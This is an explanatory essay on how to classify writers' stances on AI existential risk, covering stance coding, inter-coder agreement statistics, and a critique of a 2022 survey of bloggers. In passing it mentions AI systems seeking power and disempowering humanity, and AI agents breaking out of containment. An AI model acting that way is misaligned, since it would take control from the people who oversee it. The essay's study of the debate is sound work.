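# Classifying public stances on AI existential risk from blogs and commentary

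## What it means to classify a writer's stance on AI existential risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. People disagree sharply about how serious it is, and much of the argument takes place in informal writing such as blog posts, op-eds, newsletters, interviews and social media posts, which are written for readers and not in answer to a researcher's question. Classifying stances means reading this material and deciding whether each writer accepts the risk, rejects it or stands somewhere in between.

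Social scientists call classifying writers' stances coding. A coder assigns each text or writer to a category using a codebook, which contains written rules and examples. The main alternative is elicitation, in which researchers ask selected people set questions and record their answers, often as probabilities. Surveys of AI experts work this way and can produce a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to existential catastrophe. Coding can include people who would never fill in a questionnaire, but the coder has to infer how they would answer a question nobody asked them.

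### Which catastrophe, and by what route

The definition of existential risk is open to argument. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion less than clear and compares definitions based on lost potential with others based on lost expected value.

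Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, separate four outcomes: extinction; near-extinction, in which the human population shrinks drastically over thousands of years; loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices; and loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in private life. They count all but loss of control as existential. A columnist who expects AI systems to run governments while people get on with their lives is therefore not predicting an existential catastrophe in their sense, though another definition might include it. They also note that a stricter definition of doom has a lower probability, so two writers can give different probabilities while expecting the same future.

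AI could also lead to catastrophe by different routes. Much of the debate concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also covers misuse, such as biological and cyber attacks, and systemic risks, such as the concentration of power. Someone who dismisses the danger of misaligned AI but fears an engineered pandemic would count as a sceptic in a study of misalignment and perhaps as a believer in a study of AI risk generally.

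### Stance, sentiment and topic

A stance is a position for, against or somewhere between on one stated proposition. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023), a guide for political scientists, defines it as how an individual would answer a proposition. Burnham says the researcher must specify the exact proposition, called the target statement, decide which documents bear on it and define what counts as support or opposition. The wording of the target can change the label. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the example of a tweet in favour of legal abortion, which should be labelled "against" if the target is changed to "pro-life movement".

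Sentiment is the emotional tone of a text, and it can differ from the writer's stance on existential risk. For example, a blogger might write, "This industry will ruin our towns, cheapen our art and enrich a few dreadful men, but its technology is too incompetent to kill us all." The sentiment is negative, but the writer rejects the existential risk.

A text's topic is what it is about. Suppose a columnist writes, "I have now read the case for machine apocalypse from start to finish, and it is astrology with equations." A keyword search for AI doom would correctly return this column, but counting such hits to measure concern would wrongly count the columnist as concerned.

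Stance also differs from ideology, which *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) treats as a stable, overarching system with no particular target. Knowing that a blogger is a libertarian or a technology enthusiast is not enough to classify their stance on AI existential risk.

Mohammad and colleagues tested how well sentiment alone predicts stance. They had people label more than 4,000 tweets for both sentiment and stance toward five targets, then converted the sentiment labels into stances using whichever mapping worked best. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, this method scored 53.1 on average across the targets. Always guessing the most common stance scored 40.1, and a simple classifier trained on words and letter sequences scored 58.0. For "Climate Change is a Real Concern", the target closest to a claim about AI risk, the sentiment method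 scored 34.3, lower than the 42.1 from always guessing the most common stance. Essays give a coder more evidence than tweets do, so these scores may not carry over to them.

A related difficulty probably does apply to AI risk. In about 27% of the tweets that opposed a target, the writer gave an opinion of someone or something else, and annotators had to infer the stance from that. The classifier scored 62.5 on tweets about the target itself and 37.9 on tweets about something else. A lot of commentary on AI risk is similarly indirect. A post may ridicule the people who worry, or the companies that advertise their worry, without addressing whether AI poses an existential risk.

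### Six claims in one sentence

"AI is an existential risk" looks like a single target statement. It bundles at least six claims:

- An existential catastrophe from AI is possible.
- It is likely enough to matter.
- It could come soon.
- It would be hard to prevent.
- It ranks high among the dangers humanity faces.
- Governments, companies or researchers should do something particular about it.

A writer can hold almost any combination of these. Partial disagreement means accepting some and rejecting or discounting others. Explicit disagreement means stating directly that one rejects the target statement.

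Carlsmith's report deals mainly with possibility, likelihood, timing and difficulty. It breaks the worry into six premises, each with a deadline of 2070: (1) it becomes feasible to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand the value of power; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the deployed systems seek power with high-impact results; (5) this grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity; and (6) that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. A reader who gives every premise 80% therefore agrees with each one but still thinks the catastrophe unlikely, at about 26% (0.8 to the sixth power). Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5% in 2021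 and above 10% a year later. The report doesn't cover which interventions are available or how they compare with work on other problems, so someone could accept all its numbers and still oppose every proposed AI law.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the best-known public statement on AI existential risk. In one sentence, which includes no probability or date, it held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls that used this wording. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The populations and dates differ, so the gap is hard to interpret. Neither figure shows how many respondents expect a catastrophe, since a person with a p(doom)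 of 2% could easily sign the statement and someone at 60% might refuse because they think mitigation is hopeless.

Some published objections dispute only how much priority AI existential risk deserves. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one of them: AI poses an existential risk only given human frailty, so reducing the relevant frailty reduces the risk; and since there are already good reasons to reduce it, there is little need to devote significant resources to AI takeover scenarios. This argument does not deny that the risk exists. A coder should therefore classify someone who makes it as "against" if the target is "AI takeover deserves major funding", but not if the target is "AI could destroy humanity".

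Writers who agree that humanity will survive AI may have different reasons for thinking so and different views on policy. Cappelen and colleagues sort the reasons into four stories. Science may hit a barrier before AI becomes extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If extremely powerful systems are built anyway, their goals may keep them from destroying us, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. A commentator who counts on a scientific barrier can be relaxed about policy, while one who counts on a ban may be campaigning for it and would report a low p(doom) because others take the danger seriously.

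Stated probabilities also depend on unstated conditions. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some meanings of the phrase, including the probability of death by AI within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or, assuming superintelligence arrives, shortly afterwards. The same person could put the risk at 2% this decade and at 50% if anyone builds superintelligence. *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, from a 2026 AI Safety Camp project, addresses this with a tree that gives each branch its own likelihood and its own chance of doom. A writer who filled in the tree would be easy to classify, but hardly any op-ed gives that much detail.

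### Choices before the reading starts

Every study of this kind has to decide who counts as a commentator. A sample of people who have written about AI risk leaves out those who find the idea too silly to mention and those who find it plausible but write about other subjects. Studies can avoid that bias by sampling widely read bloggers on all subjects, but many of those bloggers will have written nothing about AI risk to classify.

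Burnham points out that the rule for including documents also determines how much information the coder has. In a test set of tweets and congressional newsletters about Donald Trump, human coders gave conflicting labels to 19.5% of the documents that mentioned Trump by name and to 34.0% of those that did not. For AI, a search for "existential risk" will favour writers who use that phrase. A post that mentions only paperclips or Skynet may express just as firm a view, but the coder has to know the references to recognise it.

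A study must also choose what unit to classify. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) allows the unit to be either a text or a user. People change their minds, so a study that classifies people needs a rule for conflicting posts, such as using the latest one. A study that classifies whole texts will encounter essays in which the writer concedes a point in one paragraph and withdraws it in another. Burnham advises cutting long documents into segments, usually sentences, which reduces noise but may put a concession and its withdrawal in separate segments. The smallest unit is a single claim. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's case against AI risk as numbered premises, several of them implicit, leading to the conclusion that the arguments for existential risk are "unfounded speculation". That conclusion judges the arguments and does not imply a probability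 of catastrophe.

A classification scheme needs a separate rule for writers who don't reveal a stance. Mohammad and colleagues asked annotators whether a tweeter supported the target, opposed it, was neutral, or gave no clue. Annotators could choose "neutral" only if there was positive evidence of neutrality. They did so in under 1% of cases, and the researchers then merged "neutral" with "no clue". A "neither" category can therefore consist almost entirely of people whose opinion is unknown. Including or excluding these people can greatly change a headline figure. If 30 of 100 bloggers accept the risk, 10 reject it and 60 never mention it, acceptance is 30% of the whole sample but 75% of those who express a view.

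The same instructions required annotators to mark support when a tweet only repeated someone else's favourable view, as in a quotation or a news story. That rule may work for Twitter, but applied to newsletters and podcasts about AI, it would classify interviewers as sharing their guests' beliefs.

### Measuring whether coders agree

A 2022 survey of bloggers relied on a single reader, and with only one coder, researchers can't separate the writers' views from the coder's habits. When two or more people code the same material separately, researchers can calculate inter-coder agreement. In the tweet study, the share of annotators who chose the majority label averaged 73.1%. It rose to 81.85% after the researchers removed the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed. Removing low-agreement cases from a study of AI commentary would be risky, because they are likely to be the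 ones in which a writer partly disagrees, and those are the cases the study most needs to classify correctly.

Raw percentages also flatter coders, who would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two coders each label 100 writers, putting 40 under acceptance, 30 under partial disagreement, 20 under explicit disagreement and 10 under no stance. If they assigned those labels at random, they would agree on about 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.30, or 30% of writers. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.57, or 57% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

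Agreement of 70% between raters can be little better than chance when one label dominates. In an example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, two raters who each give the same one of two labels 80% of the time will agree on 68% of cases by chance. Observed agreement of 70% would yield a kappa of about 0.06. Samples of commentators can easily be that lopsided, so a report of raw agreement should also give the distribution of labels.

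A kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is commonly called "moderate". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses this convention, acknowledges that the cutoffs are arbitrary. Expected agreement is also an estimate, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* notes recent criticism of Cohen's method of estimating it. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* describes a simpler method, which assumes that raters choosing by chance would pick every category equally often. With four categories, expected agreement is then 25%, and the worked example comes out at 0.60.

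Cohen's kappa in this form treats every mismatch alike, but confusing explicit disagreement with partial disagreement is a smaller error than confusing it with acceptance. Krippendorff's alpha can account for this. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and for ordered categories it gives more weight to mismatches between categories that are further apart. It also works with any number of coders and with missing codes. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example with four coders, twelve items and 7 of 48 codes missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the five categories are treated as unordered and 0.815 if they are treated as ordered, because most of the mismatches were between neighbouring categories.

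"No stance" is not a point on a scale from acceptance to rejection, so a researcher who wants to use the ordered version of alpha will be tempted to code it as missing data. The calculation then excludes every case in which one coder found a stance and the other found none.

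## A 2022 survey of bloggers, sorted by one reader

Grant Demaree's *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?* is a survey that relied on a single reader. It was published on 13 June 2022 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning where AI existential risk is a common subject. The forum's regulars call themselves rationalists. Rationalist-adjacent bloggers move in the same circles but mostly write about other things.

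Demaree wondered why these bloggers said so little about AI. They had more exposure than almost anyone to the arguments of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the best-known case that misaligned AI would be catastrophic. Yet Demaree hardly ever saw a post on the subject outside LessWrong and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog. The bloggers may not have believed the arguments, so Demaree set out to find what each had said.

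### The sample and the target statement

The sample was Alexander's blogroll, the list of blogs he recommends to readers. Using someone else's list kept Demaree from picking bloggers to suit a conclusion. But Alexander writes about AI risk and takes it seriously, so he may well recommend people who are at least patient with the idea. The results don't represent bloggers in general.

Demaree grouped the writers by their stance on the statement "Misaligned AGI is among the most important existential risks to humanity". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.

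In a footnote, Demaree describes a stronger statement that AGI was 5 to 40 years away and was the single most important risk, with an existential risk defined as one at least as bad as 7 billion deaths. Demaree dropped it because almost none of the writers had been that specific about their views.

Weakening the statement made the coding possible but less precise. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2150 can both accept the version Demaree used. "Among the most important" also has no cutoff, so it is unclear how to code a writer who ranks AI fifth. The statement is mainly about rank, which is one of the six claims bundled into "AI is an existential risk". It leaves out timing, how hard the problem is to solve, and what anyone should do about it.

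### Seven labels and three headlines

Demaree sorted 21 writers into seven categories but left out a twenty-second, Eli Dourado, because Dourado's last AGI-related post was from 2011.

| Label | Writers | Share of all 21 | Share of the 13 with a stated view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly agrees, with original analysis | 2 | 10% | 15% |
| Explicitly agrees | 4 | 19% | 31% |
| Explicitly ambivalent | 2 | 10% | 15% |
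| No opinion stated, surprisingly | 3 | 14% | – |
| No opinion stated, off-topic | 5 | 24% | – |
| Partially disagrees | 3 | 14% | 23% |
| Explicitly disagrees | 2 | 10% | 15% |

Six writers agreed with the statement, which is 29% of the whole sample, 46% of the 13 who stated any view, and 55% of the 11 who leaned one way or the other. A journalist could truthfully report either that fewer than a third of these bloggers accept the risk or that most of those who take a side do. The sample is so small that relabeling one blogger shifts a figure by 5 percentage points in the full sample and by 8 among the 13 who stated a view.

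### The passages behind the labels

The two writers in the top category had published arguments of their own. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in December 2017 that AGI would by default "wipe out all value in the universe" unless people worked hard on safety, and he later wrote a detailed analysis in response to MIRI's 2021 conversations. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had been explaining the risk to general readers since July 2021 in his series Most Important Century. In 2012, however, he had published detailed objections to MIRI's arguments, and a coder who found only those would have put him in the bottom category.

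Demaree quotes about a sentence from each of the four other writers who agreed. Jacob Falkovich, of the blog Putanumonit, called misaligned AI "an existential threat to humanity" in December 2017 and offered to match $5,000 of readers' donations. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, wrote in April 2021 that the overarching challenge was to keep the goals of increasingly powerful systems aligned with human goals. Steve Hsu, of Information Processing, said in April 2020 that the top three risks to humanity were "AI, bio, and unknown unknowns". A May 2021 PDF by the pseudonymous blogger behind Applied Divinity Studies put AI at about half of all existential risk.

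These passages all seem to agree with the target statement, but they support different parts of it. Falkovich says the threat is real but doesn't rank it. Hsu ranks AI without mentioning misalignment, and may have had misuse in mind. Only the Applied Divinity Studies figure compares AI with all the other existential risks, and it turned out to be the least reliable of the four.

The two ambivalent commentators were Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes at Marginal Revolution, and Julia Galef, who hosts the podcast Rationally Speaking. Cowen wrote in February 2022 that the subject of rogue AI "makes my head hurt". Galef felt caught between an argument too abstract to take hold of and specific scenarios that all seemed too implausible. That remark came from undated transcripts of interviews with the philosopher Toby Ord and with Piper, which Demaree guessed were from 2021 or 2022.

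Partial disagreement covered three quite different passages. In *Quickies*, a blog post from December 2017, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that many of the AI researchers he trusted most had moved towards "maybe we should start worrying". Later in the post, he was "mildly in favor" of superintelligence arriving sooner, since he would rather take his chances with an AI than with a delusional autocrat. Demaree quoted both remarks but skipped the paragraph between them, where Aaronson named authoritarianism, climate change, nuclear war and the loss of Enlightenment norms as by far the most urgent challenges, and added: "But I no longer put AI too far behind that other stuff." That sentence bears more directly on the target statement than either of the quoted remarks.

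The second passage came from Bayesian Investor's *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), a review of a book-length paper by the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler proposes building advanced AI out of many narrow services instead of one general-purpose agent, an approach called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Each service would complete a bounded task, as a translation program does, and have no goals beyond it. The blogger was "around 50% confident" that CAIS plus normal vigilance by developers would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe. Demaree took this to mean that the problems could be fairly easy to solve. But that estimate leaves about a 50% chance that these measures won't be enough, and the blogger also warned that CAIS "isn't a full solution to AI risks". Demaree dated the passage to July 2017, a year and a half before the review appeared.

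Demaree's classification of the blogger Dynomight as the third partial disagreement was close to a guess. While discussing a universal basic income in November 2021, Dynomight wondered, half in jest, about inventing jobs that would make people bottlenecks in a future AI's work, which might at least look like a way to reduce AI risk. Demaree inferred that Dynomight probably took AI risk seriously but would not endorse Yudkowsky's view, and admitted that this could be wrong.

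Both cases of explicit disagreement were based on passing remarks. One was an entry in Nintil's *Links (48)*, a list of recommended reading from June 2021. It linked to a sceptical piece by the political blogger Curtis Yarvin and added that this was "also my argument: diminishing returns to intelligence + inherent unpredictability of the world". Yarvin argues the first half in Gray Mirror's *The diminishing returns of intelligence*. He says that extra intelligence brings less and less benefit and that the smartest people alive are already near the top of the curve, so there is no AI risk. Demaree took the second half to mean that in a world this unpredictable, a superintelligent strategy has no decisive advantage over a human one.

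The other was the sixth footnote of Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed*, a February 2021 essay about a *New York Times* article on Alexander. The essay largely defends him. In the footnote, its author suggests that a critic of the rationalists should have attacked their appeals for money to stop "Skynet", the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, and asks, "If this is not a grift, what is?" Demaree was disappointed to find ridicule and no specific objection. The footnote is mostly about the people who worry and what they do with donations, which is the indirect kind of opinion that the classifier in the 2016 tweet study handled badly. But it also calls the AI risk project absurd, so the label is a reasonable inference. A commenter on the essay thought the charge of grift was uncharitable, because Alexander clearly believes in the danger and Yudkowsky seems to too.

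### Sorting without a codebook

Demaree named the seven categories but did not define them, which is a problem in borderline cases. Two of the categories cover writers with no stated opinion, and they differ in whether Demaree was surprised by the silence. Demaree classed Razib Khan, who writes about history, genetics and general science, as a surprise, and Greg Cochran, who writes about anthropology, biology, history and evolution, as off-topic. A second coder could not have told these two cases apart. The difference mattered later, because Demaree counted the surprising silences as possible disagreement and the off-topic ones as specialisation.

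Demaree also applied the standard inconsistently, judging Dynomight partly by whether they would endorse Yudkowsky's view, which is much stronger than the target statement. Many people think misaligned AGI is among the most important existential risks but reject Yudkowsky's account of it.

A codebook would also have needed a rule about how old a post could be. Dourado's 2011 post was too old to use, but Mowshowitz, Falkovich and Aaronson were classified at least partly on passages from December 2017, four and a half years before the survey. Mowshowitz and Falkovich may not have changed their minds since, but Karnofsky had changed his, and Aaronson's own post was about how his views had evolved. Commenters said that Aaronson now seemed more concerned and had started working on AI safety. By the following April he was a visiting scientist at OpenAI, as he discussed on the podcast AXRP (2023).

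The survey also had no rule for what counts as evidence. The labels look equally certain whether they were based on a long series of essays, a parameter in a PDF, a spoken remark or a bracketed comment on a link. A simple fix would have been to record a confidence level next to each label. Demaree did this informally for Dynomight, but the count of three includes that guess on equal terms with the other two cases.

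Only one reader assigned the 21 labels, so kappa can't be calculated and nobody knows how many a second reader would have matched. The five off-topic cases would probably have been easy to agree on. Most disagreements would have come from the ambivalent, partial and surprising categories, which hold eight writers in total.

Demaree also took a side on AI risk. Demaree ends the post by urging popular bloggers to write more about the subject, and credits Karnofsky's series with a high impact on Demaree's thinking. This doesn't make the labels wrong, but someone who found the subject silly might have read Galef's remark as partial disagreement.

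### How two kinds of disagreement became one number

After sorting the writers, Demaree asked again why they said so little. One theory was that some disagreed that AGI was "a major near-term threat". Demaree concluded that this explained "at least 5 (and up to 9) of the 20 blogs".

The 5 are the three partial and two explicit disagreements. The 9 also include Cowen and the three writers whose silence was surprising. The table has 21 writers, not 20, and Demaree never explains the difference. The most likely reason is that Demaree left Karnofsky out. Demaree calls him an exception because 28 of the 88 posts on his blog, Cold Takes, were mainly about AI risk, more than ten times anyone else's rate. Without him, the writers add up to 20: 9 possible disagreers, 5 specialists, Galef, and 5 who agreed but rarely brought it up.

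Demaree describes the core group of 5 as writers who "explicitly disagreed" that AGI is a threat "or took positions that imply deprioritizing it". This puts a footnote about grift in the same group as a blogger who gives even odds that normal precautions will prevent a global catastrophe. Either position might lead a person to write less about AI, so the grouping makes some sense as an explanation of silence, but it is misleading as a measure of belief. Six writers agreed that AGI is a threat, so the merged group makes opinion look almost evenly split, at 6 to 5, while counting only explicit disagreement gives 6 to 2.

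The theory also brought back the deadline that Demaree had removed from the target statement. A writer can agree that misaligned AGI is among the gravest risks to humanity but deny that it is near. The labels don't record which writers held both views, so they can't show how many doubted a near-term threat.

### What the bloggers corrected

Demaree published the name, quotation and date behind most of the labels, so anyone could check them, including the people classified. Two of those people replied in the comments.

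The Applied Divinity Studies blogger explained that the figure of one half was Toby Ord's. The PDF was about whether speeding up scientific progress would increase or reduce existential risk, and the calculation needed a number for AI, so the blogger had taken Ord's estimates at face value. "I haven't given this a ton of thought", the blogger wrote, but "basically I do think AI Risk is important". The label therefore still fit, although the figure was not evidence for it. The blogger also pointed out that Demaree had attributed the site to the wrong person. Demaree fixed the main entry, but the wrong name remains in the explanation further down.

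Nintil's author went further and withdrew the endorsement of Yarvin in an edit to the list of links on 14 June 2022, the day after the survey appeared. The author still accepted that the world is uncertain and that intelligence has diminishing returns, but argued that AGI would also have speed and parallelism, like all of Google working at 100 times the pace with no need for meetings. That alone would exceed what any group of people could do, even if no single system were cleverer than a person. The author concluded that Yarvin's post did not show that there was no reason to worry, and wrote, "I don't know exactly what I was endorsing".

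This cut explicit disagreement from two writers to one, leaving only the Skynet footnote. It also removed the only recent disagreement in the sample that came with a specific reason. Demaree added the new statement to the entry but left Nintil under "Explicitly disagrees (2)" and did not revise the total of 5. With the correction, 6 writers agree and 1 explicitly disagrees.

Demaree read the list of links correctly. Its author had written "also my argument" next to an argument against AI risk, and trained coders would probably have chosen the same label. Even with perfect inter-coder agreement, they would have been wrong about what the author believed a year later, and perhaps about what the author believed at the time. A codebook and a second reader protect against a coder's quirks, but they do little when a writer endorses an argument without thinking it through. In such cases it helps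 to ask the writer.

Both bloggers who replied had something to correct, but people with a complaint are more likely to reply, so these two replies are weak evidence of the error rate among the other 11 who had stated a view.

### Was Cowen being polite?

Commenters argued over Tyler Cowen. One noted that Cowen likes "Straussian" readings of books and films, which look for a meaning the author has hidden, and suggested that he might write that way too. On this theory, Cowen thought rogue AI was too unlikely to deserve any thought, but said "it makes my head hurt" to avoid offending anyone.

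Demaree found this plausible and suggested that Cowen might alienate his audience if he argued openly against AI risk. Many of the people funded by his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, belong to the effective altruism movement, which takes the risk seriously. Demaree added that this was a terrible way to have a productive argument. Another commenter replied that Cowen rarely has arguments, because he states strong positions on his blog and almost never engages with the comments.

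The full text of Marginal Revolution's *Are nuclear weapons or Rogue AI the more dangerous risk?* (2022) gives less reason to look for a hidden meaning. Cowen explains that a leader of the effective altruism movement had urged him over lunch to write about the question. Then Vladimir Putin declared a nuclear alert, and Cowen decided that a short post might be more effective. Demaree quotes Cowen calling the topic complicated and then naming nuclear war as the greater risk, but replaces the reasons in between with an ellipsis. Cowen doesn't take any particular form of technological progress for granted on any time frame, least of all "exotic" claims about the next few decades, whereas nuclear weapons already work. He adds that there was no economic growth for most of history, and that past thinkers had a poor record of prediction when judged by more than the famous ones who got big things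 right.

In the post, Cowen is openly sceptical about how soon, or whether, the technology will arrive, but he doesn't claim that rogue AI is impossible. A risk can also come a distant second to nuclear war and still be among the most important. "Ambivalent" and "partially disagrees" are both defensible labels for the post. Reading politeness into it would require the coder to know Cowen's motives, and the same method could turn almost any mild statement into its opposite. Cowen later argued that nobody can predict where AI will lead, and Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*.

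### Why they said so little

Disagreement was only the first of Demaree's eight possible reasons for silence. The other seven were:

- AI risk is unusually hard to think and write about.
- The best writers don't feel they understand it well enough.
- There is little demand for such posts, and LessWrong and Alexander already meet it.
- The people who work on AI risk are a difficult audience, and Yudkowsky might get angry.
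- Writing about AGI for a mainstream audience looks weird.
- Some of the bloggers are specialists in other things.
- A bad presentation of the arguments might inoculate readers against a better one.

Demaree attributed how little five of the blogs wrote about AI risk to specialisation, and cited Cowen and Galef for the difficulty of the subject. For the five bloggers who agreed but seldom wrote about it, Demaree suspected a mix of difficulty, lack of expertise, their audience and fear of doing harm.

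The two bloggers who replied mostly described something like a lack of expertise. The Applied Divinity Studies blogger had nothing "particularly smart to say", and felt bad about this and spent a few days trying to learn more every couple of years. Nintil's author likes to read nearly everything on a subject before writing about it, thought that decent summaries already existed, and believed AGI was still some way off. They compared the problem to an asteroid with an 80% chance of hitting the Earth in a year, which they wouldn't do much about because other people would be more motivated and better placed.

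A commenter on Demaree's post raised a reason that wasn't on the list, quoting the columnist Matthew Yglesias, who was not in the sample. Yglesias explained that he didn't write that everyone should worry more about out-of-control AI because he knew several smart people who did, and "they do not have much in the way of smart, tractable policy ideas". Demaree accepted that this was probably a key reason for writers with mainstream audiences, and proposed a policy of putting some kinds of AI research on the US Munitions List, the register of military technology under export control. The paperwork would burden researchers, and publishing parts of their work would become illegal. Another commenter suggested that AI researchers may prefer to keep quiet because their work may advance dangerous capabilities as well as safety.

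One commenter objected to Demaree's advice that popular bloggers should write more, asking why Demaree had raised so many good reasons for silence and then ignored them. Demaree replied that the difficulty, the lack of expertise and the risk of doing harm were real but easy to overcome with help from someone knowledgeable. The commenter thought Demaree badly underestimated how scarce experts' time is. Piper could probably get a couple of hours with a leading researcher by calling in a favour, the commenter said, and Karnofsky dealt with such people as part of his job, but most bloggers didn't have that access.

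These explanations weaken the upper end of Demaree's estimate. Demaree bet that the three surprising non-writers had come across MIRI's arguments and would have written about them if they had found them "true and important". The survey's results suggest otherwise, since apart from Karnofsky, even the bloggers who mentioned AI risk did so in one or two posts out of hundreds. If a blogger accepts the risk and mentions it in one post in 200, the chance of finding no mention in 100 posts is 0.995^100, or about 61%.

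## What the same bloggers have written since 2022

Readers can check some of Demaree's labels against what the bloggers wrote over the next four years. If a label no longer fits, the writer may have changed their mind, or Demaree may have misread them. Other writers first discussed AI risk after June 2022.

This comparison covers seven of the 21 writers and keeps Demaree's target statement, "Misaligned AGI is among the most important existential risks to humanity". The new labels are one reader's judgement, which no second coder has checked and none of the writers has confirmed. The comparison leaves out Galef, Khan, Dynomight, Bayesian Investor, Karnofsky, Tanner Greer of The Scholar's Stage and eight others, so it doesn't show whether their views have changed or whether those who had been silent have since taken a position.

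### Aaronson changed his mind

Scott Aaronson's change of view is the clearest, because he announced it himself. Demaree had classified him under partial disagreement, based on a 2017 post.

In 2023, while working on AI safety at OpenAI, Aaronson asked in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* why he was "still not fully on board" with Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a misaligned AI releases self-replicating nanobots that turn everyone to goo. He wondered whether he was too much of an academic conformist to endorse anything that sounded weird, but he had published things on the same blog that were far more likely to get him into trouble, and by then even Henry Kissinger was discussing the danger in the *Wall Street Journal*.

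Renewing Aaronson's "partially disagrees" label on the basis of that post would have been a mistake, or at least premature. He was doubting one particular story about how the world ends, involving nanobots, and a person can reject that story and still rank misaligned AGI among the gravest risks.

Aaronson moved further in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. In a post with the same title, he wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did and that "the least I can do is update". He was also about to debate Soares on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an intelligent system could have almost any goal, which he called one of the crucial underpinnings of their case. So he was apparently moving towards their conclusion while still willing to argue about a premise.

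By September 2026, Aaronson's position needed little interpretation. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge civilisation would face in our lifetimes, and "you and I were wrong about it". He mentioned his worries about misalignment and urged mathematicians to consider working on the problem. He gave no probability of extinction and thought there was still enormous uncertainty about what the rest of our lives would look like. But agreeing with the target statement requires neither a probability nor a forecast, so "explicitly agrees" fits.

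Aaronson says that events changed his mind. As he remembers it, sceptical computer scientists twenty years ago thought there would be warning signs before a machine takeover. AI agents would break out of containment, and AI would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even one of the million-dollar Millennium Problems. The sceptics thought that would be the time to panic. He describes his current position as "merely the conservative, skeptical position of 2006", updated for a year in which these things had happened.

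People tend to remember their old views as more consistent than they were, so this account may overstate Aaronson's consistency. If it is roughly right, he held a conditional view for a long time, and a label such as "partially disagrees" leaves out the condition. A coder who had recorded what would change his mind could have better predicted what he wrote in 2026.

### Cowen was less ambivalent than he sounded

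Demaree called Tyler Cowen explicitly ambivalent because Cowen had written that rogue AI made his head hurt. Cowen's later statements all lean towards scepticism, some only slightly.

In December 2022 Cowen gave a talk at the University of St Andrews about effective altruism. The blog New Savanna quoted part of it in *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023), with "color him skeptical" in the headline. In the quoted passage, Cowen describes the worry that AGI "may pulp us into paperclips" and says that how this worry became part of the movement is an interesting historical and sociological question. He doesn't say there that the worriers are wrong, but the blogger's reading is plausible, because people usually ask why someone believes a thing when they don't believe it themselves.

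Cowen then dropped one of his original reasons for doubt. In February 2022 he had refused to take exotic claims about future technology for granted. In a March 2023 essay he wrote that nearly everyone alive had been living in a bubble "outside of history", with American hegemony and no truly radical technological change. *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, a republication of that essay, treats AI as the end of the bubble. He now believed in the technology but still wasn't much alarmed.

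In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen reposted EconTalk's own description of his interview on the podcast. According to that description, he argued that people worried about AI needed to make a more convincing case, and that they were too willing to empower the state to reduce a risk that was "far from certain". These objections to the arguments and proposed remedies don't amount to denying the risk.

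Readers also had trouble classifying Cowen's position. Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the March essay in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, and one commenter there summarised Cowen's position as "unlikely / unknown" and called it a weak argument. These are different stances, because thinking an AI catastrophe unlikely means at least partly disagreeing with the target statement, while thinking its probability unknowable is closer to ambivalence.

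Cowen was more direct in an interview with the magazine *The Point*, quoted on the Stanford blog The Book Haven: "I've never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world". "Never" includes February 2022, so this gives some support to the commenters who suspected he was being polite. It doesn't prove them right, since he could have been unconvinced by the argument and also found it bewildering.

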